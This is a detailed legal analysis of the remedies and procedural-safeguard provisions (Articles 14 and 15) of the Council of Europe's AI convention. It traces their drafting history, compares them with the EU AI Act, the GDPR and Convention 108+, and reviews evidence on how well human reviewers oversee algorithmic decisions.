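# Remedies and procedural safeguards in the Council of Europe's AI convention (Articles 14 and 15)

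## The treaty and whom it binds

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (CETS No. 225, "the Convention") is the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. States that join it undertake to keep activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Two of its 36 articles concern the position of the individual. Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations arising from AI systems, including what information a person needs to contest a decision and where to complain. Article 15 covers procedural safeguards and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system rather than a human.

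The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, is a Strasbourg-based organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its members are the 27 EU states and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (ECHR), which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The Council drafts treaties that each state can choose whether to join, but unlike the Union, it cannot pass regulations that apply directly to companies and authorities in its member states.

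Work on the treaty began in 2019, and from 2022 a Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the text. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 member states drafted it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

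### A framework convention and its commentary

The convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature has eight chapters. Chapter I states the convention's purpose and scope and defines an AI system. Chapter II sets general obligations to protect human rights and democratic processes, and Chapter III adds principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. Chapter IV, "Remedies", consists of Articles 14 and 15. Chapter V covers risk management, Chapter VI covers implementation, Chapter VII covers follow-up and co-operation, and Chapter VIII contains the final clauses.

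The treaty is a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and leaves states a considerable margin in carrying them out, whereas an ordinary convention imposes more concrete obligations and gives rights to persons. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice to a feasibility study that a Council of Europe committee published in December 2020. The committee thought that detailed duties might be premature for the technology, that rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and that more states would be willing to join a framework convention. Such conventions are the exception among Council of Europe treaties. The drafts illustrate the difference between the two forms: early versions gave "AI subjects" rights of their own, including a right to human review, which the negotiators removed in the July 2023 draft.

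The Convention mostly requires "each Party" to "adopt or maintain" measures. A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has ratified the Convention; a signatory has only signed it. The word "maintain" allows a Party to keep existing law that already meets its duties. Under Article 1(2), the measures can be legislative, administrative or of another kind, and Parties must grade them by the severity and probability of harm to human rights. Someone who relies on Article 14 will therefore usually do so through a domestic statute or procedure that implements it.

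Alongside the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) published an Explanatory Report, an official article-by-article commentary. The report opens with a disclaimer that it "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation", although it may help readers understand the provisions. Stoyanova nonetheless gives it real weight. The negotiators settled the report and the treaty together, so a court could treat the report as part of the treaty's context, or as a supplementary means of interpretation, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for interpreting treaties. There are also few other sources to consult. Since the 1960s the Council of Europe has refused to publish its negotiating records, and it publishes explanatory reports instead. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory documents on this treaty, the secretariat answered in April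 2025 that states' positions were not publicly accessible.

In a passage that bears on all of Chapter IV, the Explanatory Report states that the drafters did not intend any provision to "create new human rights or human rights obligations". The same paragraph, however, describes Chapters II to VI as containing "various legally binding obligations", whose purpose is to make existing human rights obligations effective where AI is involved. The two statements are consistent if the new duties are ancillary to existing rights. For example, a Party may have to ensure that someone documents how a benefits system works. No earlier treaty spelled out that duty, but the right it protects already existed. The main dispute about Articles 14 and 15 is how much, given this limit, they add to existing law.

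The commentary also gives parties latitude in how they implement the treaty. They may use non-binding guidance, circulars, internal procedures or the case-law of their courts, and appropriate administrative measures can satisfy any duty to adopt or maintain "measures". But the drafters add that a reference to domestic law does not exempt parties from their international obligations, so they remain responsible for the result whichever means they choose.

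### Public authorities, private companies and the exclusions

Article 3 sets out whose AI systems the Convention covers. An activity involving an AI system falls within its scope only if it has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The extent of a Party's duties then depends on who is using the system.

The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly, from supranational bodies down to municipalities, and includes private persons when they exercise official powers. If a city pays a software company to score applications for housing benefit, the city is still subject to Articles 14 and 15. It is less clear whether the Convention applies in full to a private hospital or school that provides what many people would call a public service. Stoyanova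 points out that the treaty and the commentary use several different phrases for the link with the state ("acting on behalf", "prerogatives of official authority", delegation of responsibilities), and that the meaning of public power is itself contested.

For private actors acting on their own behalf, such as a bank that scores its own loan applicants, each Party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner conforming with the Convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when signing or ratifying, and may amend the declaration at any time. The early drafts had covered public and private actors alike, but the negotiators dropped that approach in July 2023.

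Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because the Explanatory Report allows administrative and even voluntary measures for private actors. That seems right about their legal form, but the choice matters for Chapter IV. A Party that applies Chapters II to VI must ensure that the bank's rejected applicant can get the information and complaint procedure described in Article 14. A Party that chooses other measures still has obligations to that applicant, but they do not necessarily include that information or procedure. Under either option, the Party's existing human rights obligations continue to apply.

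Three declarations were on record in October 2026, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*:

- Norway declared on signing, in a single sentence, that it shall apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors.
- Ukraine, signing in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" and did not specify them.
- The European Union declared on ratifying that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that market or use AI systems in the Union, "through the implementation of" its own AI Act. It added that other Union law may contribute.

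Norway and the Union have picked the same option, but the Union has also named the instrument, so what a person can demand of a private company in the Union depends on the Act and related laws. The other 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, had no declaration in the table. They need not make one before they ratify, so nobody can yet tell whether Articles 14 and 15 will apply to private companies in those countries.

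A Party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. This exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity, not on the agency or the software. According to the Explanatory Report, ordinary law enforcement stays within scope as long as national security is not at stake, and so do dual-use systems intended for purposes other than national security. The Convention therefore covers a police force that uses face recognition to find a burglar, but probably not an intelligence service that uses the same program against foreign spies. National defence is excluded entirely, a limit that the drafters took from the Council of Europe's Statute.

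Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights. Testing an unfinished fraud detector on old, anonymised files would normally be exempt, but a trial on live claims that stops payments when the detector flags one would not.

Federal states can also narrow their commitments through a reservation, the only one the treaty permits. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federation may reserve the right to take on obligations only as far as its constitutional division of powers allows, provided that the Convention applies to the central government. This reservation could matter a good deal in the United States, where state and local bodies run most policing and much of the welfare system.

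### Signatures, ratifications and the path to entry into force

In October 2026 the Treaty Database listed 21 signatures: 15 by member states of the Council of Europe, five by non-members (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and one by the European Union. Only the Union had ratified the treaty, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

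Under Article 30, the Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Even if four more signatories had ratified in October 2026, the Convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Articles 14 and 15 therefore do not yet bind anyone as treaty law, including the Union.

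The Union's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the Union is not one. Its own members cannot easily supply those three either, because under the Union's founding treaties only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the Convention is such an agreement, since the AI Act already covers largely the same ground, and concluded that "only the Union should become a party". This is why all 15 member states that have signed are outside the Union, and the absence of France and Germany does not indicate reluctance.

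This leaves 19 states that could provide the three ratifications: the 15 that have signed, plus Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye, which have not. The remaining one may come from any eligible signatory, such as Canada or Japan. Switzerland has been discussing its path to ratification. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes an anniversary conference that had this topic on its programme.

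The European Commission wants the Union to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body of Party representatives that will follow up on how the Convention is applied. If the Union failed to get them, the Commission would propose letting the member states accede alongside it. But the Conference adopts its rules of procedure after the Convention enters into force, so this fallback cannot help bring it into force.

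### The AI Act as the Union's means of implementation

Unlike the Convention, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, grew out of product safety law and puts duties directly on those who develop or use AI systems, public or private. It also sorts systems by risk, with the heaviest duties on a "high-risk" class, whereas the Convention has no fixed classes. The Council of the EU's decision of August 2024 authorising signature, which Stoyanova quotes, nevertheless provides for the Convention to be implemented "exclusively" through the Act and other relevant Union law. That other law includes the General Data Protection Regulation and the directives against discrimination.

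In its proposal, the European Commission listed the Act's provisions that correspond to Chapter IV, including information for affected persons, complaints to an authority, and notice that one is interacting with an AI system. The list supported an argument about competence, for which a large overlap is enough, so it does not establish that the Act matches every duty in Articles 14 and 15.

Nor does all of the Act apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general transparency duties kept their original date, as the law firm Cobalt, in *Digital omnibus on AI*, stresses. The dates are now these:

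| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Transparency duties (Article 50), including notice that one is interacting with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, credit, policing and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products under EU safety law in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
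| Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The postponed duties include human oversight of high-risk systems, which is Article 14 of the Act, not of the Convention. Apart from its prohibitions, the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must still bring such systems into compliance by August 2030, but a private lender's unchanged credit-scoring program has no deadline. If the Convention enters into force before December 2027, the Union will be bound by the duties in Chapter IV while much of the Act, its chosen instrument, does not yet apply. Until it does, the Union will have to rely on data protection law and its other existing rules.

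## The right to a remedy and to the information needed to use it

Article 14(1) requires each Party to ensure that "accessible and effective remedies" are available for human rights violations that result from activities within the lifecycle of AI systems (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 14(2) adds three more specific duties. Parties must ensure that (a) information about AI systems is documented and passed on, (b) this information is sufficient for people to contest a decision, and (c) people can complain to an authority.

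Suppose a tenant applies to her city for housing benefit. The city uses a program bought from a software company to score every application's risk of fraud from 0 to 100. The tenant scores 87, mainly because she has changed address four times in two years, and the city refuses the benefit. She had changed address so often because she was moving between emergency shelters. The refusal letter says only that her application failed verification.

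### What counts as a violation, and as an effective remedy

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report gives "violations of human rights" the meaning it already has in the ECHR, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (a United Nations treaty of 1966) and the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969, as far as each treaty binds the Party concerned. The term therefore covers harm only where someone has breached a right that the state already has to respect or protect. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) might have reached further, as it called for redress for "any unlawful harm or damage" to human rights. In December 2023 the negotiators were still choosing between "violations" and a broader phrase about unlawful harm to the rights of individuals and legal persons.

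The ECHR contains no right to housing benefit, but the European Court of Human Rights treats a benefit as property if domestic law entitles a person to it. The ECHR also forbids discrimination in granting such benefits. The tenant therefore has an arguable claim under the ECHR if she met the legal conditions for the benefit, or if the score disadvantages a protected group.

The three treaties describe the remedy differently:

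- Article 13 of the ECHR guarantees an effective remedy before a "national authority".
- Article 2 of the International Covenant also guarantees an effective remedy. A competent judicial, administrative or legislative authority must decide the claim, and the state must enforce the result.
- Article 25 of the American Convention gives a right to simple and prompt recourse to a competent court or tribunal.

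The authority under Article 13 of the ECHR need not be a court, but other ECHR provisions, notably the right to a fair trial in Article 6, sometimes require access to one. Ævarsdóttir (2024), who reported on the draft AI convention for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, makes both points in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*.

According to the Explanatory Report, a remedy is effective if it can directly put right the situation complained of, and accessible if it has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful for the person concerned. In its case-law, the European Court of Human Rights requires a remedy for anyone with an "arguable" claim, so the tenant need not prove a violation to have her claim heard. The remedy must be effective in practice as well as in law, but it can be effective even if she is not certain to win.

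In *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000), the Grand Chamber of the Strasbourg Court found a breach of Article 13 even though Bulgaria's Supreme Court had heard the case. The Bulgarian government had replaced the registered leadership of the country's Muslims. When the ousted Chief Mufti appealed, the Supreme Court held that the government had full discretion and did not examine the substance of his complaint. The same court later ruled in his favour twice, but the government refused to comply. By the same reasoning, the tenant would lack an effective remedy if an appeal board had to accept the 87 and could check only whether the city had followed its own procedure, or if the city could ignore the board's ruling.

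### The limit to existing obligations

Paragraph 1 requires a Party to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", so it does not oblige a Party to create a remedy that no other international law requires. For a state bound by the ECHR, the paragraph mainly confirms that the duty to provide a remedy still applies when an AI system contributed to the breach. For Canada and Japan, which have signed the Convention but cannot join the ECHR, that duty would come from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

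The limit could matter to the tenant if she relied only on the right to adequate housing in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. That treaty has no remedies clause like Article 13, although the UN committee that monitors it expects states to provide appropriate remedies.

Negotiators added the phrase that limits whether a Party must provide remedies late in the drafting, between 18 December 2023 and 15 March 2024. The Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) required Parties to provide remedies "in a manner appropriate to" their domestic legal systems and their other obligations under the treaty. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December added, in brackets, that the manner must be consistent with international obligations. Both versions concern how a Party provides remedies. The limit on whether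 it must provide them appears in the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), dated 15 March.

Paragraph 1 also requires remedies to be "consistent with" the Party's domestic legal system. The Explanatory Report limits such references to cases where domestic law protects human rights better than international law. A Party could therefore choose between a tribunal and an administrative appeal for benefit cases, but it could not justify offering no remedy on the ground that its law provides none.

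Paragraph 2 repeats neither of the qualifications in paragraph 1. Its opening words, "With the aim of supporting paragraph 1", tie its duties to remedies for violations. But the Explanatory Report refers to "specific new obligations" in this article, so the limit in paragraph 1 probably does not apply to paragraph 2.

### From documentation to disclosure

When a caseworker refuses a benefit because a rent receipt is missing, the applicant can send the receipt. But a score of 87 comes from a combination of data and weights that the tenant cannot see, and the caseworker may not be able to see it either. The Explanatory Report describes this as an "information asymmetry" and adds that people may not even know that a system has affected their rights. Without this information, the tenant might be unable to explain to even an excellent tribunal what was wrong with the score.

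Subparagraph (a) first calls for documenting relevant information about the AI system and its "relevant usage". The July 2023 draft covered only usage, and the negotiators added the system itself by December. The tenant needs both. A usage log would show that the program gave her an 87 on a certain day and what the staff did next. Only documentation of the system could show that address changes raise the score, or that the program often errs about people without stable housing. The drafters' commentary on Article 8, the general transparency principle, mentions a system's purpose, known limitations, data origins and training methods as things to record or communicate.

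The information must then go to "bodies authorised to access" it. Under the Convention, each Party decides which bodies these are. A data protection authority, an equality body or an ombudsman would be natural choices. Unlike the tenant, such a body can compare thousands of scores and find out whether the program flags shelter residents more often than others.

The affected person receives the information only "where appropriate and applicable", and a Party may have it "made available or communicated", so publication can sometimes replace individual notice. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) went further, providing that people would be told when a system made or substantially informed a decision affecting their rights. It also provided, where appropriate, for explanations in plain and understandable language.

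Still, subparagraph (b) narrows the discretion that the adopted text leaves. The information must be sufficient for affected persons to contest the decision, which they cannot do unless they receive it. If the city refused the tenant based on her score, it could hardly call disclosure inappropriate unless an exception applied.

According to the Explanatory Report, to be "sufficient" the information must suit the context, be clear and meaningful, and "critically" give the person an effective ability to use it in proceedings. Neither the program's source code nor the number 87 alone would help the tenant. If she learns that the score counted against her and that four address changes drove it up, she can ask the shelters to confirm her stays. The drafters suggest that transparency could take the form of a list of the factors a system considers. Such a list might be too little for her, since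 it would show that address history is one of perhaps forty factors but not that it decided her case.

The drafters also accept that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached an output, and they treat transparency in such cases as a matter of degree. But subparagraph (b) has no exception for systems that are hard to explain. If the city cannot tell the tenant enough to contest the score, the natural conclusion is that the city should not base a refusal on that score.

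People must also be able to contest "the use of the system itself", though only "where relevant and appropriate". The tenant might argue, for example, that the city should not score applicants for fraud at all. The July 2023 draft treated contesting the use of a system the same way as contesting a decision.

Article 14 lists no exceptions to disclosure, but the Explanatory Report permits them in the interest of public order, security and "other important public interests", where human rights treaties provide for them and they are necessary. The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 had a separate article on restrictions, which required them to be based in law, necessary and proportionate. The city could plausibly keep the exact weights secret so that fraudsters cannot tailor their applications, but it would find it much harder to justify hiding the use of the score from everyone it refuses.

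Trade secrets are not in this list. The drafters mention them in the commentary on Article 8, where Parties must balance them against transparency. The software company's interest in secrecy may therefore affect how the city explains the score. For instance, the city could describe the factors without handing over the model. But that interest is a weak reason to give the tenant less information than she needs to contest the refusal.

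### The two thresholds

The information duties apply only to systems that have the potential to "significantly affect human rights". In December 2023 the negotiators were still considering an alternative, "potential to interfere with" human rights, which is the expression Article 3 uses for the scope of the whole treaty. That broader wording would have applied the documentation duty to nearly every AI system the Convention covers. The adopted wording excludes systems such as a spam filter in a city housing office.

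Each Party decides whether a system meets this significance threshold, in view of its human rights law and the circumstances. Because the threshold includes the word "potential", a Party cannot wait for proven harm before it requires documentation, which helps the tenant. The Explanatory Report also lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses whose adverse effects could become human rights violations. A Party would struggle to argue that a system that can cause people to lose their rent support does not meet the threshold.

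Subparagraph (b), on contesting decisions, sets a second threshold by covering only decisions "made or substantially informed by" the use of the system. The Parties again define the expression, consistently with the human rights law that applies to them. The phrase goes back to the first draft of 2022, but no draft defined it. The equally authentic French text has "fondées en grande partie" ("based in large part"), which arguably requires the system to play a larger role than "substantially informed" does.

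How this works out for the tenant depends on what the city does with her score.

Suppose the program itself issues a refusal whenever a score exceeds 80. The system has then made the decision, and subparagraph (b) plainly applies.

Suppose instead that a caseworker looks at the score and then signs the refusal. The score may still have substantially informed the decision. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone who scores above 80 and the tenant's file contains no other reason, it has done so on any sensible definition. The score probably did not substantially inform the decision if the caseworker telephoned the shelters, checked the tenant's income and refused because her income was too high. The usage records are needed to tell how often caseworkers depart from the score.

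Finally, suppose the score only orders the queue. High-scoring applications wait longer, and an officer who never sees the score later refuses the tenant because of her income. The refusal is then probably outside subparagraph (b). But if the tenant waited five months and lost her flat, she could argue that placing her at the back of the queue was itself a decision made by the program. She could also try to contest the use of the system. The documentation duty may still apply, because it depends on how the system can affect people's rights, not on its part in a particular refusal.

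### Complaining to an authority

Subparagraph (c) requires "an effective possibility for persons concerned to lodge a complaint to competent authorities" and contains neither threshold. The tenant whose score only set her place in the queue must therefore be able to complain, and so must someone who suspects that a system affected them but cannot yet show how. The complaint must still concern a possible human rights violation, because subparagraph (c) serves the purpose set out in paragraph 1.

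The July 2023 draft had no such clause. The clause appeared in brackets in December, with a reference to the national oversight body that each Party must set up or designate under Article 26. The adopted text refers only to "competent authorities", and Ævarsdóttir unsuccessfully proposed mentioning courts as well. The Explanatory Report states that the authorities may include the oversight mechanisms "referred to in Article 25". This is a slip, since Article 25 deals with international co-operation. Oversight was Article 25 in the July 2023 draft, so the number may be left over from that version.

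Under Article 26, oversight bodies must act independently and impartially and have the powers and resources they need. The drafters accept a unit within a government body if it is functionally independent. The article does not require these bodies to overturn individual decisions. If the tenant's complaint leads only to a recommendation that the city review its software, the city may have satisfied subparagraph (c), but she still needs an appeal that can get her the benefit, which is the subject of paragraph 1. The drafters add that effective redress may in some cases include complaints by public interest organisations, where domestic law allows them. A tenants' association could then bring a pattern of refusals to the authority.

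### How Article 14 differs from EU law and Convention 108+

If the city is in the European Union, the tenant also has rights she can invoke directly under the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 85 of the AI Act allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. The authority takes the complaint into account in its supervision, but the article gives the tenant no right to a decision on her benefit. A complaint under the Convention concerns human rights violations, including those that don't breach the AI Act.

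Article 86 of the Act is closer to subparagraph (b). A person can demand an explanation from whoever used a high-risk system to take a decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only to most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits, and only where other Union law does not already provide the right. It applies even if a human took the final decision, as long as the decision was based on the system's output.

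Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union read this broadly in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a bank, which then refused a loan. The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the bank made the decision but only SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated. The tenant's case is similar if the software company calculates her score. If the city calculates it and a city caseworker follows it, the same reasoning seems to apply, but the judgment did not concern that arrangement.

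In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Article 14 is less specific, but a Party could use this standard to decide what information is "sufficient". For instance, the city might tell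 the tenant that with one address change instead of four, she would have scored 41 and passed.

Convention 108+, the 2018 revision of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, also applies to states outside the Union that join it. Its Article 9 entitles people to have their views considered before a purely automated decision significantly affects them, unless a law with suitable safeguards authorises the decision. It also entitles them to learn, on request, the reasoning behind data processing when the results are applied to them. This second right applies even when a decision is only partly automated, so it could help the tenant even in the queue case. Like the GDPR, however, Convention 108+ covers only personal data, a limit that Article 14 does not have.

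| Provision | The program refuses | A caseworker follows the score | The score only orders the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 14(2)(b) | Applies | Probably applies | Doubtful for the refusal; arguable for the delay |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies | Applies | Doubtful |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies | Probably applies after SCHUFA | Doubtful |
| Convention 108+, right to have one's views considered | Applies, unless a law with safeguards authorises the decision | Doubtful | Doubtful |
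| Convention 108+, right to the reasoning | Applies | Applies | Probably applies |

Articles 21 and 22 of the Convention preserve stronger protections in other laws and treaties, so a tenant in the EU can use whichever of these rights serves her best. A tenant in Canada or Japan cannot rely on EU law or Convention 108+. Article 14 could make more of a difference there if those countries ratify the AI convention, depending on what their domestic law already provides.

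## Procedural safeguards and notice of dealing with an AI system

Article 14 mainly helps people after a decision has been made, such as a tenant whose city has refused her a benefit. Article 15(1) also covers how the decision is made. Under it, each Party "shall ensure" that people have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. The duty in Article 15(2) to notify people that they are dealing with an AI system is weaker.

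### Guarantees that must stay effective

A procedural safeguard applies within or around a decision, and people can rely on it whether or not anyone has violated their rights. A remedy follows a violation and puts it right. If the city has to hear the tenant before refusing her, that hearing is a safeguard, while a tribunal's later order that the city pay is a remedy. Some procedures can be both. An internal review of the refusal guards against the program's mistakes, and it is also a remedy if the refusal violated her rights and the reviewer can reverse it.

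Article 15(1) refers to the safeguards in applicable international and domestic law rather than listing its own. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, Parties must ensure that existing guarantees "remain available and effective in the artificial intelligence context". Suppose national law entitles applicants to comment before a city authority refuses them and to receive reasons afterwards. The authority could comply on paper by opening an online comment box that nobody reads and sending every refused applicant the same sentence as its reasons. Applicants would still have both rights, but neither would be effective, and the Party would be in breach of Article 15(1). However, Article 15(1) would not create a right to comment if neither domestic nor international law provided one.

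Article 15(1) covers systems that significantly affect human rights, whereas Article 14 covers systems with the "potential" to do so. The Council of Europe's July 2023 *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* had "potentially" in square brackets in Article 15(1)'s threshold, but the adopted text omits it. Taken literally, the adopted wording would give the tenant her safeguards only once the system had affected her, which is too late for a hearing before the refusal. It makes more sense to ask whether the system significantly affects applicants' rights in normal use.

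In another respect, the adopted text is broader than the July draft. The draft applied only where a system took or substantially informed a decision, while Article 15(1) requires a significant impact but not a decision. The tenant whose score merely put her at the back of the queue for five months could therefore invoke Article 15(1), even if she could not use Article 14 to contest the eventual refusal.

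### Human review in the drafts

Article 15 does not mention human review, although the idea predates the convention's first draft. Amoroso (2026), in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, traces it to the 2020 feasibility study, which listed human control and oversight among the principles that existing law did not expressly secure. A December 2021 preparatory paper then called for a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions "as a minimum".

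The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) would have given people the right to have a human review any decision that an AI system had taken or substantially informed, if it affected their human rights or other legal rights and interests. Separately, it would have given them the right to know that they were interacting with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human in addition or instead. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept both rights in January 2023, but limited review to decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms.

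By July 2023, the general phrase about guarantees, safeguards and rights had replaced the right to human review. An asterisk marks the July article as a proposal by the committee's chair that the members had not yet discussed, so the states had not necessarily agreed to the change. The July article still included the option of human contact. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December dropped that option, though its article began by "recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]". The adopted text contains neither that option nor those words. If the city replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, the tenant cannot use Article 15 to insist on speaking to a person.

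Under paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, when an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it cannot override, and the people overseeing it should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

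This is the only safeguard the paragraph names, but "should" and "for instance" mark it as a recommendation. The negotiators had a proposal for a right to human review and adopted a text without it, so the wording of Article 15(1) is a poor basis for claiming one.

Article 15(1) can still protect human review where other law provides it. For example, if a program rejects a bank customer's loan application, the GDPR gives the customer the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The EU must keep that right effective once the Convention binds it.

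### Amoroso's argument for a duty

Amoroso accepts that the text of the treaty imposes no duty of human oversight, and derives one from general human rights law instead. The argument runs as follows:

1. Given its disclaimer, the Explanatory Report can guide the interpretation of Article 15 only as a supplementary means and does not bind the Parties.
2. States must take measures to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights. The European Court of Human Rights developed this duty largely in cases about dangerous industries and environmental hazards, and its logic extends to AI.
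3. Human involvement reduces errors. AI systems misread context, invent information and can be fooled by small changes to their input. Humans also err, but in different ways, because they understand what a decision is about.
4. No technical measure, such as an AI system that checks itself, can replace human judgment now or in the foreseeable future.
5. States must therefore provide for human oversight where AI systems take or substantially inform decisions that could harm human rights.

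The reading of the Explanatory Report is sound. Amoroso contrasts this report with the one on Convention 108+, which the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed as part of the context for interpreting that treaty.

The duty to reduce risks is also well established, but it usually leaves states a choice of means. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), which concerned deadly mudslides, the Strasbourg Court found that Russia had failed to protect residents, but repeated that states may in principle choose the practical measures. This duty can make human oversight obligatory only if no other measure would suffice, so the conclusion that oversight is obligatory depends heavily on the claim that human judgment is irreplaceable.

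Amoroso also relies on Article 16 of the Convention, which covers risk management, and quotes the requirement that adverse impacts be "adequately addressed". The quoted words come from Article 16(3), not 16(2) as Amoroso states. That provision only requires measures that "seek to ensure" this result, and it leaves the choice of measures open.

### How well human reviewers perform

One objection to the claim that human involvement reduces errors is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount contrary information. The drafters knew of this bias, which the commentary on Article 10 lists among the sources of discrimination.

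The EU Policy Lab (2025) described an experiment similar to the tenant's situation. Human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. According to the European Commission's abstract, the 1,411 participants were equally likely to follow either system. Their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

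HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports another experiment, in which people chose among equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Without AI advice, they picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the advice was severely biased, they chose the system's preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The bias in their choices therefore came from the system they were supposed to check.

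The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people working on an annotation task were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. A caseworker who can accept a score of 87 with one click, but must write a page to depart from it, is in a similar position.

Training may help people reject incorrect AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of its results, and the cadets did so in 3.9% of theirs. But the cadets did not seem less reluctant than the public to follow correct advice. The study left out cases in which the system fails to flag a problem and the human misses it too.

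A further difficulty for Amoroso is that an AI system may make fewer mistakes without human involvement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A human with the final say can therefore add errors when the AI system is the better of the two.

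But averages can hide the cases in which a human helps most. *Man and machine* also reports that some judges outperformed algorithmic recommendations and that additional information made their decisions easier to predict, which suggests they were using it. A caseworker who calls the shelters and learns why the tenant moved four times has the same kind of advantage over the program.

The order of work also affects accuracy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a human and an AI system first judge a case independently, and a human approves the final choice. This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations, except when the humans did no better than chance. The city could have caseworkers assess the file before they see the score.

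So human involvement reduces errors only under some conditions, and Amoroso in effect concedes this by warning that time pressure and deference to superiors can turn oversight into rubber-stamping. The claim that nothing can replace human involvement is weaker still, because Amoroso does not compare it with technical alternatives, such as a second system that checks the first. The claim will also need retesting as systems improve. The argument supports a duty to use human review where it makes decisions safer, but not a general duty to provide it.

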